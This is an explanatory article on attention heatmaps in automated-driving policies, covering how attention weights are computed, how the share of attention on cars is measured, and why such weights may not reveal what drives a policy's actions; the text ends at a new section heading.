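# Attention heatmaps in driving policies: how attention on cars is measured, and whether it shows what drives decisions

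## What is an attention heatmap, and what does it show about a driving policy?

An attention heatmap is a picture of the weights that an attention layer, a common component of modern neural networks, gives to the parts of its input. In research on automated driving, the input is a traffic scene and the network is a driving policy, a function that turns what a vehicle observes into an action or a planned path. When a policy gives large weights to an approaching car, that car stands out in the heatmap, and researchers often say that the policy "looks at" it. A heatmap is easy to make and read, but it is harder to judge how much it reveals about the policy's decisions, because that depends on how the network computes and uses the weights.

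### Driving policies and how they learn

Driving policies differ in how much other software processes their input first. Traditional systems split driving into perception, prediction, planning and control, with a separate component for each. An end-to-end policy, as Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, is one trainable model that turns raw sensor data into driving actions. Many research policies fall between these two and receive a list of objects that a simulator or a perception system has already extracted.

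The policy in *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) takes in lane geometry, traffic lights, the route, static obstacles, the position, velocity and heading of surrounding road users, and the motion of the ego car (the car that the policy controls). At each time step, it outputs one number for steering and one for acceleration. Other policies choose from a few actions, such as "slower" or "faster", or output a whole path for a separate controller to follow.

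Imitation learning is one of the two dominant training methods. Engineers record an expert, usually a human driver, and train the policy to reproduce the expert's actions from the expert's observations. This scales well because large logs of human driving exist, but the logs contain only situations that the expert got into. Once the policy drives, its small errors carry the car into situations that no demonstration covered, where, as *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) explains, the errors can compound. A policy can also learn the wrong cue. Canevaro and colleagues point to Diffusion Planner, an imitation-trained planner that loses nearly 10 percentage points of driving performance when it receives extra information about the ego car's motion. They interpret this as the planner turning a useful cue into a shortcut. Presumably, the car's current motion predicts the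 expert's next move well without being the reason for it.

In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, usually in a simulator, and a reward function scores what happens. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected sum of future rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward can be very simple. In *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, Leurent and Mercat (2019) gave their policy 1 point for driving at maximum speed and subtracted 5 for a collision. The drawbacks are that somebody has to write a reward that produces good driving, and training often needs a lot of simulation.

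Imitation and reinforcement learning can be combined. Canevaro and colleagues train with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, but their reward measures how closely the car keeps to the position and speed of a logged human driver. On one test of nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving logs, their network scored 32.36 after plain imitation and 86.51 after this hybrid training. The comparison understates how well imitation can work, since more elaborate imitation-trained planners reach about 83 on the same test. Still, the same architecture can evidently produce very different policies depending on its training, so a finding about one policy's heatmap may not apply to the other's.

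### Inside an attention layer

Some driving policies have no attention weights to draw. DriveMLP, for instance, averages over the encoded vehicles instead. Most policies that do have them are based on the transformer, a network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. They mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of attention, and people have inspected the weights ever since.

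An attention layer works on tokens, each of which is a vector of numbers standing for one unit of input. By multiplying with learned matrices, the layer computes a query for each token that is to receive information, and a key and a value for each token that can supply it. The query and the keys serve for matching; the value is the content that gets passed on. The layer takes the dot product of a query with every key, divides by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, and turns the resulting scores into weights with the softmax function, which replaces each score $s_i$ by $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. The weights are therefore positive and sum to one. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, this is

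$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Suppose an ego car waits at an intersection with three other cars around it. The numbers are invented. The keys have length 4, so the divisor is 2, and the ego car's query is (2, 0, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car from the left | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.64 | (0, 2) |
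| Car ahead | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |
| Ego car | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| Car driving away | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | (3, 0) |

The exponentials of the four scaled scores are 20.09, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 31.19. Dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output is 0.64 × (0, 2) + 0.24 × (1, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.03 × (3, 0), or about (0.42, 1.52). The rest of the network receives this vector. The output depends on both the weights and the values, but a heatmap shows only the column of weights.

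The weights are also relative, so removing the car from the left raises the weight on the car ahead from 0.24 to 0.67, though nothing about that car has changed. Without the divisor, the car from the left would have received 0.86 of the weight instead of 0.64. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the divisor because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores make the softmax's gradients tiny, which stalls learning.

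Real networks repeat this operation many times. A layer usually has several heads, which run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices and its own set of weights. In self-attention every token has a query, so each head produces a table of weights with one row per query. Layers are then stacked (the original transformer's encoder has six), and a skip connection adds each attention step's input to its output, so a token's content can reach the next layer without passing through any attention weight. A transformer policy with 12 layers and 6 heads per layer computes 72 tables of weights for a single moment of driving. To draw one heatmap of such a policy, researchers have to choose a layer, a head and a query, or a rule for combining them.

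### Patches of a picture, or named objects

The heatmap's appearance depends on what the tokens are. For images, the usual design is the vision transformer, an image classifier described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). It cuts a picture into equal square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and adds a learned code for the patch's position. The network processes these patches together with an extra token that corresponds to no part of the picture, and it classifies the picture from this token's final state. A heatmap can overlay the picture with the weights that link the extra token to the patches.

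Kargar and Kyrki (2021), in *Vision Transformer for Learning Driving Policies in Complex Multi-Agent Environments*, applied this method to a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. The input is an 80-by-80-pixel bird's-eye image showing the road, the route and all vehicles. The extra token becomes an "action" token, from which the network derives one of two commands, go or stop. The version whose heatmaps they show uses patches of 8 by 8 pixels, so each image produces 100 patch tokens. Bright areas in the heatmap mark high weights, though Kargar and Kyrki caution that the values are relative within each image. The patches are not labelled by object, and one may contain half a car and some road, so measuring how much weight falls on cars requires first identifying which pixels are cars.

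That step is unnecessary with object and map tokens, because each token already belongs to a known object or map element. In *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) studied policies that they and other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on recorded traffic scenes. Each policy receives 280 tokens: 5 for the ego car, 40 for other road users, 200 for points on the road, 25 for traffic lights and 10 for waypoints along the route. The 40 road-user tokens describe the eight nearest road users at five successive moments, so the weight on each road user is spread over five tokens. The queries come from 16 learned vectors that don't represent any object, and the researchers average over these vectors and over the heads to get a single weight per token.

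### The ego-attention network

Leurent and Mercat's network is much simpler, which makes it the easiest place to see what a driving heatmap consists of. They trained it by reinforcement learning to cross a simulated four-way intersection with up to 15 vehicles in view. The input gives each vehicle's position, velocity and heading, and a shared encoder turns each vehicle's numbers into a vector. The network has one attention layer with two heads. A linear layer computes a query from the ego car's vector alone, while keys and values come from every vehicle, including the ego car. Each head therefore produces one row of weights, with one weight per vehicle, much as in the table above. Another layer combines the heads' outputs, and a skip connection adds the ego car's own encoding. A decoder then estimates the total future reward of slowing down, keeping the same speed or speeding up. The policy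 picks the action with the highest estimate, and a separate controller steers.

The design uses a weighted sum because the number of cars at an intersection varies, and the policy should not depend on the order in which a program lists them. A plain network that took the vehicles as a fixed list learned to speed up and crashed often. A convolutional network that took them as a grid waited until the intersection was completely clear. The attention network learned to slow down and then use the gaps in traffic.

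Leurent and Mercat draw the attention weights as lines from the ego car to every vehicle, with width proportional to the weight and one colour per head. One head concentrates on vehicles from the left and the other on vehicles in front and to the right. The weight on a car tends to grow as the car comes closer. In one scene, the ego car has stopped, and most of the weight is on an incoming car whose destination is still unclear. As soon as that car's heading shows that it is turning right, the weight on it drops and the ego car accelerates. When the intersection is free, the weight is on the ego car itself.

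Researchers still use the design as a point of comparison. Contreras, Poh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High-Level Decision Making with an Interaction-Aware Attention-Based Network in Autonomous Driving*, tested it against three other networks, all trained by reinforcement learning. At their simulated intersection, it earned the highest reward and had the fewest runs that ended early. Their own network, which first compresses information about the surrounding vehicles into a small fixed set of vectors, drove faster there, but they concede that the early compression makes attention maps harder to extract.

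### Three claims that one heatmap can serve

One possible explanation of the scene with the turning car is that the policy attended to the car, predicted that it would turn off, and therefore went. This explanation combines three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One claim is about where the weights lie, for example that the weight on the incoming car was high and then fell. Anyone with access to the network can check this by choosing a layer, head and query and reading off the weights. Benabdelouahad and colleagues deliberately stay close to this kind of claim. They ask whether the training reward shifts attention between categories such as road users and route, and they state that they do not claim the weights explain decisions.

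Another kind of claim is about what information the network holds, for instance that its internal vectors encode the other car's heading or likely path. One could test this by trying to recover the heading from those vectors. Leurent and Mercat make a claim of this kind when they write that their architecture captures patterns of interaction between vehicles. Part of their evidence comes from the policies' behaviour rather than their attention weights. From the same starting position, a policy trained on a road without priority yields to incoming cars, while one trained on a priority road drives more aggressively.

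The strongest claim is that something in the scene caused the action, for example that the ego car pulled away because the other car turned. The direct test is to change or remove the other car, keep everything else the same, and see whether the policy still does the same thing. Kargar and Kyrki make this kind of claim when they say their heatmap lets the ego car determine "which surrounding cars are important to its next decision". Maps computed from gradients or from perturbed inputs are also used to identify what caused an action.

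The claims are partly connected, because a policy that brakes for a car must hold some information about it. But a network can hold information that it does not act on, and the definition of an attention weight does not guarantee that the network holds information about the car or that the car affects its action. Experiments are needed to find out whether attention, information and an effect on the action occur together in practice.

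### Faithful and plausible explanations

Research on language models provides two terms for judging a heatmap offered as an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) accordingly defines an explanation as plausible if it is convincing, whether or not the model was right or the explanation is faithful.

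A program that always highlights the nearest car in the ego car's path could produce sensible heatmaps without any access to the driving policy. Jacovi and Goldberg describe another hypothetical case, in which a text model's heatmap highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using these heatmaps would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust the odd-looking ones, but the heatmaps would not show how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human approval nor improved human performance can establish faithfulness. By the same reasoning, a heatmap that puts its weight on the car a human driver would watch is evidence only of plausibility.

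Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating a heatmap as a claim about which inputs mattered, and testing that claim by erasing inputs. Erasing the inputs the map ranks highest should change the decision, while erasing the lowest-ranked ones should not. They note that such tests assume that the parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they do not necessarily endorse. Traffic can easily violate it. If two cars block the same gap, removing either one leaves the ego car waiting, even though the two cars together are the only reason it waits.

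They also argue that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs, than to ask for a plain yes or no. Any explanation simplifies the network it describes, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. For example, a heatmap might be a good guide to a policy at intersections but a poor guide to the same policy on a motorway.

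## How is the share of attention on cars measured?

The share of attention on cars is the fraction of a policy's attention weight that falls on cars. To compute it, researchers reduce the policy's many tables of weights to one weight per token, estimate what fraction of each token is car, multiply each weight by that fraction, and add up the results. Each step involves choices, so two careful researchers could report 20% and 38% for the same policy in the same scene.

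### One weight per token

The weights can be hard to get because fast implementations of attention typically return only the weighted sum of the values and never store the full table of weights. Benabdelouahad and colleagues rebuild the table from the network's queries and keys. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *VLG-Drive*, replay every attention step of their imitation-trained planner and check that the replayed outputs match the originals to within about 0.00002. Without such a check, a small mistake in the reconstruction could produce a convincing heatmap that doesn't match the planner's actual attention.

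Researchers then have to choose a query, and it makes sense to choose one that feeds the action. The planner in *VLG-Drive* has eight queries, one for each half-second step of the planned path, and Zhang and colleagues use all of them. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model that writes its path as text, using imitation first and then reinforcement learning. They use the tokens that spell out the points of the path as queries. Other networks have no obvious query to choose. CIL++, the imitation-trained policy in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, averages all its output tokens before it computes steering and acceleration, and Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024) also average the attention weights over every query.

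The choice of layer can matter even more. *VLG-Drive* covers all of the decoder's layers, Porres and colleagues take the last one, and Benabdelouahad and colleagues take the first. *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) reports that in eight scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives, one kind of planner has 94–100% of its last-layer attention on five cells of the rear camera's image. In the planner's first layer, at most a fifth of the attention is on the front camera. A heatmap of the last layer alone would suggest that the planner uses little besides a few spots behind the car. Some researchers combine the layers, for instance by attention rollout, which adds an identity matrix to each layer's attention matrix to account for the skip connections and then multiplies the matrices. The result then depends on the combination rule as well as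 the network.

Averaging attention weights over heads is common because the averaged weights still sum to one. But an average can hide specialised heads, like the two in Leurent and Mercat's network, which concentrate on cars from different directions. If one head has 0.60 of its weight on a car and the other has 0.10, the average is 0.35, the same as if both heads had 0.35 on it. Looking at the heads separately shows whether any of them singles out a particular car.

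When the policy reads more than images, the share on cars also depends on whether it is measured against attention to the image or against all attention. Suppose 40% of a query's attention goes to image patches and the rest to text or the vehicle's own speed. If cars receive 27% of the attention to the image, they receive only about 11% of all attention. The choice hardly matters in *VLG-Drive*, where 99.94% of the planner's attention is on the image grid, but it could matter a lot in a model that reads a long written instruction.

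### Adding up the weight on cars

For image patches, researchers lay a segmentation mask over the picture. The mask labels every pixel by the kind of object it belongs to, so it shows what fraction of each patch is car. If $a_p$ is the weight on patch $p$, with all patch weights summing to one, and $c_p$ is the fraction of the patch that is car, the share is

$$s_{\text{car}}=\sum_p a_p\,c_p$$

Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, use this formula for robot arms that follow written instructions, with bowls and drawers in place of cars. Before adding up the attention weights, they scale them by gradients to emphasise regions that influence the action.

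In an invented example of the formula, a picture has 16 patches, and a car fills all of patch A, the left half of patch B and the top quarter of patch C. One patch of sky has the largest weight, and the remaining twelve patches have equal weights of about 0.027, which total 0.32.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.30 (sky) |
| Row 2 | 0.027 | 0.20 (A, 100% car) | 0.10 (B, 50% car) | 0.027 |
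| Row 3 | 0.027 | 0.08 (C, 25% car) | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Row 4 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

The share of attention on the car is 0.20 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.27, or 27%. Whether 27% is a lot depends partly on how much of the picture the car fills, which here is about 11%.

Other counting rules give different answers. Counting every patch that the car touches gives 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.08, or 38%. Counting only patches that are more than half car gives 20%, because B is exactly half car and is excluded. Changing "more than half" to "at least half" includes B and raises the result to 30%.

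Fractional coverage avoids such jumps, but it is still a convention. The network computes one key and one weight for the whole of patch B, so we can't tell from the weight how much is due to the car half and how much to the road half. The share on cars is at least 0.20, the weight on patch A, which is all car, and at most 0.38, the total weight on patches that contain any car. The 27% is a sensible value between these limits, and a careful report could give the limits too.

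Object tokens avoid this problem because $c_p$ is 1 for a car and 0 for everything else, so the formula reduces to a sum of attention over the car tokens' positions. Benabdelouahad and colleagues add up the attention at positions 5 to 44, counting from 0, to get the share on other road users. The ego car is also a car, so one has to decide whether to count it. In the four-token intersection example, the three other cars have a share of 91%, and including the ego car would make it 100%.

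The list of objects also limits what the share can measure. If a policy receives only the eight nearest road users, its share of attention on the ninth is zero, however important that one may be. In *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026), which concerns the imitation-trained planner PlanT, the list covers objects within 50 metres behind the ego car and within a 100-metre-long ellipse ahead of it, so a fast car beyond that range isn't included in the denominator.

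### Lining up the heatmap with the picture

Attention grids are much coarser than the images they cover. The policy in *AEGIS* (2025), trained by reinforcement learning, has an attention map with one sixteenth of the image's height and width, so each cell covers 256 pixels. Its input is a segmentation image, which makes it easy to tell which pixels belong to cars but doesn't make the cells any finer. *AEGIS* and CIL++ also run a convolutional network before the attention layer, so each cell includes information from some pixels outside its own square. A heatmap therefore shows sharper borders between cells than really exist.

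Coarse cells cause the most trouble for small, distant cars. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen, 2026) describes in unusual detail how to map a car to cells, because its method is meant to increase an already trained model's attention on one particular car. The model divides each 576 by 320 pixel image into a grid of 18 by 10 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. A detector draws a box around the car ahead. Dividing the box's corner coordinates by 32 and rounding down gives the first and last row and column, and every cell in that range counts as the car.

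Counting every touched cell is reasonable for their purpose, but a share measured this way would favour distant cars. A car 20 pixels wide and 15 high covers 300 pixels. If it sits where four cells meet, those cells contain 4,096 pixels, almost 14 times the car's real area. A nearby car of 130 by 100 pixels touches at least 20 cells, and 20 cells have only about 1.6 times its area. This difference would distort a test of whether a policy neglects distant cars. Fractional coverage, which weights each cell by how much of it the car fills, would remove most of the bias, but it would still count some of the attention on a cell that is 7% car, even though most of that cell shows something else.

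Resizing can shift the whole map. Cameras, segmentation tools and policies often work at different resolutions, and a picture cropped or rescaled along the way no longer matches its mask. Prasad and colleagues warn that subtle changes in how the software resizes images can invalidate the mapping without any error message. They run the detector on the same resized image the model receives, read the grid size from the model's own output, and reject any run in which a car's tokens fall outside the image's part of the sequence. If the mask in the 16-patch example moved one patch to the right, it would cover all of B, half of a road patch and a quarter of another, and the measured share would drop from 27% to 12% although the policy and its attention were unchanged.

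Enlarging the 4-by-4 grid to overlay it on a photograph can introduce another error. If researchers spread each patch's weight evenly over its pixels and add up the weight on the car pixels, they get exactly the 27% given by the formula. The resulting heatmap looks blocky, so a common alternative is bilinear interpolation, in which pixel values change gradually from the centre of one patch to the centre of the next. This looks better but spreads weight across the edges of the car. In the example, it lowers the measured share to about 21%, mostly because patch A, which is all car, loses weight to the lightly weighted patches around it. For a car beside a heavily weighted patch, interpolation would raise the share instead. Measuring on the original grid, as Zhang and colleagues do, avoids this error, and researchers can still use the smooth version as an illustration.

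### Simulator masks and predicted masks

In a simulator, the mask is exact because the software labels each pixel with the object it belongs to, but researchers still decide which objects to include. Porres and colleagues build masks from the CARLA driving simulator that include cars, pedestrians, traffic lights, road signs, lane markings and road borders, but only within a certain distance of the ego car. They use these masks as training targets. If someone used them to measure attention, weight on a car beyond that distance would count as weight on the background.

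For real recordings, another neural network usually has to predict the mask, and its mistakes affect the measured share. It may miss a distant car or include some of the road around a nearby one. In the 16-patch example, a mask that missed the part of the car in C would lower the share by only two points, to 25%, while a mask that covered all of B would raise it to 32%. Porres and colleagues imitate these mistakes by adding irregular blobs of noise to their simulator masks, with finer disturbances on large objects such as cars.

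Darwish and colleagues compared simulator masks with masks from a segmentation tool, though for robot arms in a simulated kitchen. Their monitor stops the robot when the attention shares on objects drift from the pattern of successful runs. It caught 87%, 87%, 96% and 100% of failures for four policies with simulator masks, and 82%, 87%, 92% and 100% with the tool's masks. The drawers were indistinguishable at 256 by 256 pixels, so the tool merged three drawers and their cabinet into one object, which caused some of the missed failures. The comparable mistake in traffic would be merging a row of parked cars into one object. The total share on cars would stay the same, but the share on any one car would be meaningless.

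The result is encouraging, but it probably understates the effect on the shares, because Darwish and colleagues recalibrated the monitor on the predicted masks, so a constant error in the shares would largely cancel out. They also kept the simulator's mask for the robot's gripper. When they used the tool to track the gripper too, the gripper's mask spread into the arm, and detection for the first policy fell to 76%.

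### Thresholds

To decide whether a policy attended to a particular car, researchers sometimes set a threshold and keep only the patches with attention weights above it. They then usually ask what the retained area consists of. The makeup of that area is a different quantity from the attention share, because every retained patch counts equally, regardless of its weight.

The cut-off can decide the answer, as the 16-patch example shows:

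| Patches kept | Which ones | Car's part of the retained area |
|---|---|---|
| All | All 16 | 11% |
| Weight above 0.05 | A, B, C and sky | 44% |
| Weight above 0.15 | A and sky | 50% |
| Weight above 0.25 | Sky | 0% |

With a cut-off of 0.15, the policy seems to divide its attention equally between the car and the sky, but at 0.25 the car no longer appears in the heatmap. The sky patch could be an attention sink, a token that collects weight although its content matters little to the output, and thresholding does not correct for this.

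A fixed cut-off also doesn't carry over from one policy to another. Attention weights sum to one, so they shrink as the number of tokens grows. If each of the 16 patches were cut into four and its weight divided equally, the largest weight in the picture would be 0.075, and a cut-off of 0.15 would leave nothing. Rescaling each heatmap separately solves this problem but makes heatmaps harder to compare, because a bright region in one may carry less weight than a dim region in another. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) shows driving heatmaps normalised this way, which makes the pattern within each map easy to see. The caption describes the maps as selected cases that illustrate reading patterns "rather than causal contributions".

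A percentile cut-off keeps the same number of patches each time. The top quarter of the 16-patch grid, for example, is A, B, C and the sky. Zhang and colleagues use the top 5%, about 77 of 1,530 cells, when they choose which cells to alter in an experiment. This rule works at any scale, but it would select cells even if the weights were almost identical everywhere, and a picture of those cells would make the policy appear to have clear priorities.

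A third option is to keep the smallest set of patches that together hold a given share of the weight. For 50% of the weight, this set is the sky and A, and the car makes up 50% of it. For 80%, the set has nine patches and the car's share falls to 19%, and for 90%, it has 13 patches and the car's share is 13%. The size of the set also shows how concentrated attention is, since a smaller set means more concentrated attention. However, the choice between 50% and 90% is still arbitrary, as is the choice of a threshold that separates relevant from irrelevant objects in a ranked list.

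One solution is to try many thresholds and look at the trend. *Learning Where to Attend Like a Human Driver* (Palazzi, Solera and colleagues, 2016) did this for human drivers, using 74 five-minute recordings of eight people wearing eye-tracking glasses. Each video frame had a gaze map, smoothed over space and time, that gave every pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to lie within the driver's focus. A segmentation network sorted the pixels into ten categories, such as road, vehicles, people, buildings and sky. Palazzi and colleagues then raised the gaze-map threshold in equal steps, so that the retained area shrank towards the point where the driver was looking, and recorded what proportion of that area belonged to each category at each step.

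Palazzi and colleagues took a rising curve to mean that the driver was looking at that kind of object. The curves rose for vehicles, people, traffic lights and road limits. They fell for pavements, buildings, trees and sky, which suggests that these were merely close to what the driver was looking at. The method doesn't depend on a single cut-off, which would be somewhat misleading here because buildings and trees take up a noticeable part of the retained area even though their curves fall. Palazzi and colleagues caution that the results depend on the eye tracker's precision and on the segmentation, whose quality they could judge only by eye.

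By their reading, the sky would count as the focus in the 16-patch example. The sky patch makes up 6% of the whole picture, but its share of the retained area rises to 25% at a cut-off of 0.05, 50% at 0.15 and 100% at 0.25, while the car's share rises and then collapses. Human drivers rarely stare at one patch of empty sky, and an occasional glance would disappear among hours of recordings. But a network can put heavy weight on the same uninformative token in every frame, and averaging would not remove it. The sweep is still useful for policies, but anyone reading the curves should first check whether a few tokens dominate at high cut-offs.

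Human gaze is also an imperfect standard for judging attention weights, because a gaze map records where drivers' eyes pointed, and drivers may take in more or less than that. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) reviews evidence that drivers sometimes look straight at an approaching motorcycle and fail to notice it, and that experienced drivers can keep a car in its lane using peripheral vision alone.

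### Scores that compare a heatmap with a mask

Research on image explanations has several standard scores for how well a heatmap matches an object. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, describe two older ones and propose two of their own. Applied to the 16-patch example, they give these results:

| Score | What it measures | Result |
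|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Whether the highest-weighted pixel is on the object | Miss |
| Intersection over union, cut-off 0.05 | Overlap of retained area and object, divided by their combined area | 44% |
| Intersection over union, cut-off 0.15 | The same | 36% |
| Mass accuracy | Fraction of total weight that is on the object | 27% |
| Rank accuracy | With an object of K pixels, the fraction of the K highest pixels that are on it | 43% |

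The pointing game uses only one pixel, so the sky patch alone decides the result. Arras and colleagues point out that a method that always picks the centre of the image scores well, since photographers tend to put the subject there. Dashboard camera footage has a similar bias, because the car ahead is often near the middle.

Intersection over union needs a threshold, and it gives higher scores to heatmaps that cover the whole object. Arras and colleagues object that a network may need only part of an object. In traffic, a policy might rely on a car's brake lights, and a heatmap that correctly showed only the brake lights would score badly. The table also shows that the better threshold can depend on the measure. Intersection over union is better at 0.05 than at 0.15, while the fraction of the retained area that lies on the car is better at 0.15.

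Mass accuracy equals the attention share as long as each patch's weight is spread evenly over its pixels. Rank accuracy uses only the order of the weights. It takes the highest-weighted pixels, as many as the car covers, and measures the fraction that lie on the car. The car in the example covers the area of 1.75 patches, so the selected pixels are the whole sky patch and three quarters of A. Only the pixels from A are on the car, so rank accuracy is 0.75/1.75, or 43%. A single extreme weight distorts rank accuracy less than it does mass accuracy. If the sky patch's weight rose from 0.30 to 0.60 and all other weights shrank in proportion, mass accuracy would fall from 27% to about 15%, but rank accuracy would stay at 43%.

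These scores can be called "accuracy" only when it is known which object the correct answer depends on. Arras and colleagues met this condition by using computer-generated pictures of simple shapes on a plain grey surface, with questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The background contains no useful information, so if a network answers correctly while the heatmap highlights the background, something is probably wrong with the heatmap. In street scenes, it isn't known in advance which objects a decision depends on. A policy that stops at a red light may have good reason to give little weight to cars, so a low score on the car mask wouldn't be an error.

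Arras and colleagues also tried ten ways of merging a heatmap's colour channels into one value per pixel, and for each explanation method they reported the one that scored highest. They disclose this, and it is a fair way to compare methods at their best. A driving study that did the same would try every layer, head and threshold, then publish the combination with the highest share of attention on cars. With dozens of tables of weights to choose from, even a policy whose attention didn't favour cars would probably show a high share in at least one of them.

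### Shares reported for driving policies

Driving papers often describe their heatmaps in words. For example, *AUGUstus* (2026) reports that without a certain kind of additional training, final-layer attention is "dominated by the lead vehicle", and that with it, attention extends to adjacent vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. This may well be right, but "dominated" could mean 30% or 80%, so another researcher can't check it against a different policy.

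Benabdelouahad and colleagues measured the share of attention on other road users for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Averaged over 50 recorded traffic scenes, it is 5.6% for one policy and 4.2% for another, whose reward lacked the first one's terms for near-collisions, comfort and speed limits. Both policies have the same architecture and training data and were measured in the same way, so the difference between them is easier to interpret than either number alone. The percentages are low partly because road points have five times as many tokens as road users. Road users also include more than cars, so the share on cars alone could only be lower. The averages also depend on the choice of scenes, because any policy's share on other road users is zero when the road is empty.

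*VLG-Drive* measures the share of attention on the driver's path, but the same method would work for cars. Zhang and colleagues project the path that the human driver took onto the camera images and mark the cells around it. These cells make up 2.19% of the total and receive 12.89% of the attention, about 5.9 times their share of the area. The paper also reports a ratio of 6.74, the average of the ratios for each scene. Both figures are correct, but scenes in which the path covers very few cells can have very high ratios, which raise the average. The sample is small, with 12 scenes, three for each of four kinds of route command.

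They also add up attention by camera, which requires no mask. When the command is to turn left, 36.9% of the attention is on the front-left camera and 23.6% is on the front-right one. For right turns, the front-left camera gets 15.1% and the front-right one gets 32.8%. These figures are hard to get wrong because the boundaries between the cameras' images are already known. But they are less specific, because a left-facing camera captures the road and the kerb as well as the traffic.

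Yang and colleagues use a score called Attention Mass. They average the attention maps over all path tokens, add up the attention inside boxes around traffic objects, and divide by the total area of the boxes. The score therefore measures attention per unit of box area, not the share of attention that falls on the objects. The boxes cover barriers, traffic lights and pedestrians as well as cars. Over 1,000 scenes, their model's mean score is 0.0319, and they report a significantly lower one for a baseline without the model's special training on traffic objects. The test favours their model because the object detector that draws the boxes for the score also supplied the boxes for that training, and because the scenes come from the training portion of the dataset.

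Dividing by area turns the share into a density, which can fall even when the share rises. In the 16-patch example, the car has a weight of 0.27 over 1.75 patches, or 0.15 per patch. If a second car fills one of the light background patches, with a weight of 0.027, the share on cars rises from 27% to 30%. The density falls from 0.15 to 0.11 because the second car has less weight per patch than the first. A policy driving through heavy traffic could therefore have a high attention share and a low Attention Mass in the same frame.

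## Why can a policy attend to one thing and act on another?

Even a carefully measured attention share describes only one factor in a long calculation. After computing the weights, the network multiplies them by value vectors, adds the result to information from skip connections, and repeats this over many layers and heads. At any of these steps, something other than the object with the most weight can come to decide the action. The reasons are mostly arithmetic, so small examples can show how this happens, but experiments are needed to measure how often it happens in a real policy.

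### A large weight on a small vector

Suppose a policy brakes when a braking score gets high enough. One attention head gives the car ahead a weight of 0.6 and a red traffic light a weight of 0.1. At a weight of 1, the car's value would add 0.1 to the score and the light's value would add 3.0. The car therefore contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the light contributes 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.30. The light raises the score five times as much as the car does, but a heatmap of the attention weights would still highlight the car more.

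Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the output of an attention head so that both factors are visible:

$$y=\sum_j \alpha_j\, f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the weight on token $j$ and $x_j$ is the layer's input vector for that token. $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn this vector into a value, and $W^O$ converts the value into the format the rest of the network uses. Each token adds the vector $\alpha_j f(x_j)$ to the output. Norm-based analysis uses the length, or norm, of that vector in place of the weight.

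Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length of $f(x)$ typically varied by about 22% around its mean, which would only blur a heatmap. In the most variable head, however, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. The separator token that marks the end of a paragraph in BERT's input receives very large weights, but the larger the weight on it, the shorter its vector tends to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it adds little to the output. For ordinary words there is almost no such relation (−0.06).

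The same researchers trained a system to translate German into English and used its attention to guess which German word corresponds to which English word. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms. The error rate is based on word pairs that people consider correct, so this modest improvement doesn't directly show which words changed the translation.

Norm-based analysis also leaves out the direction of the vectors. In the four-token intersection example, the car from the left has a weight of 0.64 and a value of (0, 2), so the length of its contribution is 1.28. The car ahead is next, with 0.34. If a later layer computes the braking score from only the first number of the output, the car from the left adds nothing to the score, although it ranks first by weight and by norm. The car driving away, with a weight of 0.03 and a value of (3, 0), adds about 0.1.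 Finding out what matters for braking therefore requires tracing each contribution through to the braking score.

### What a token holds after several layers

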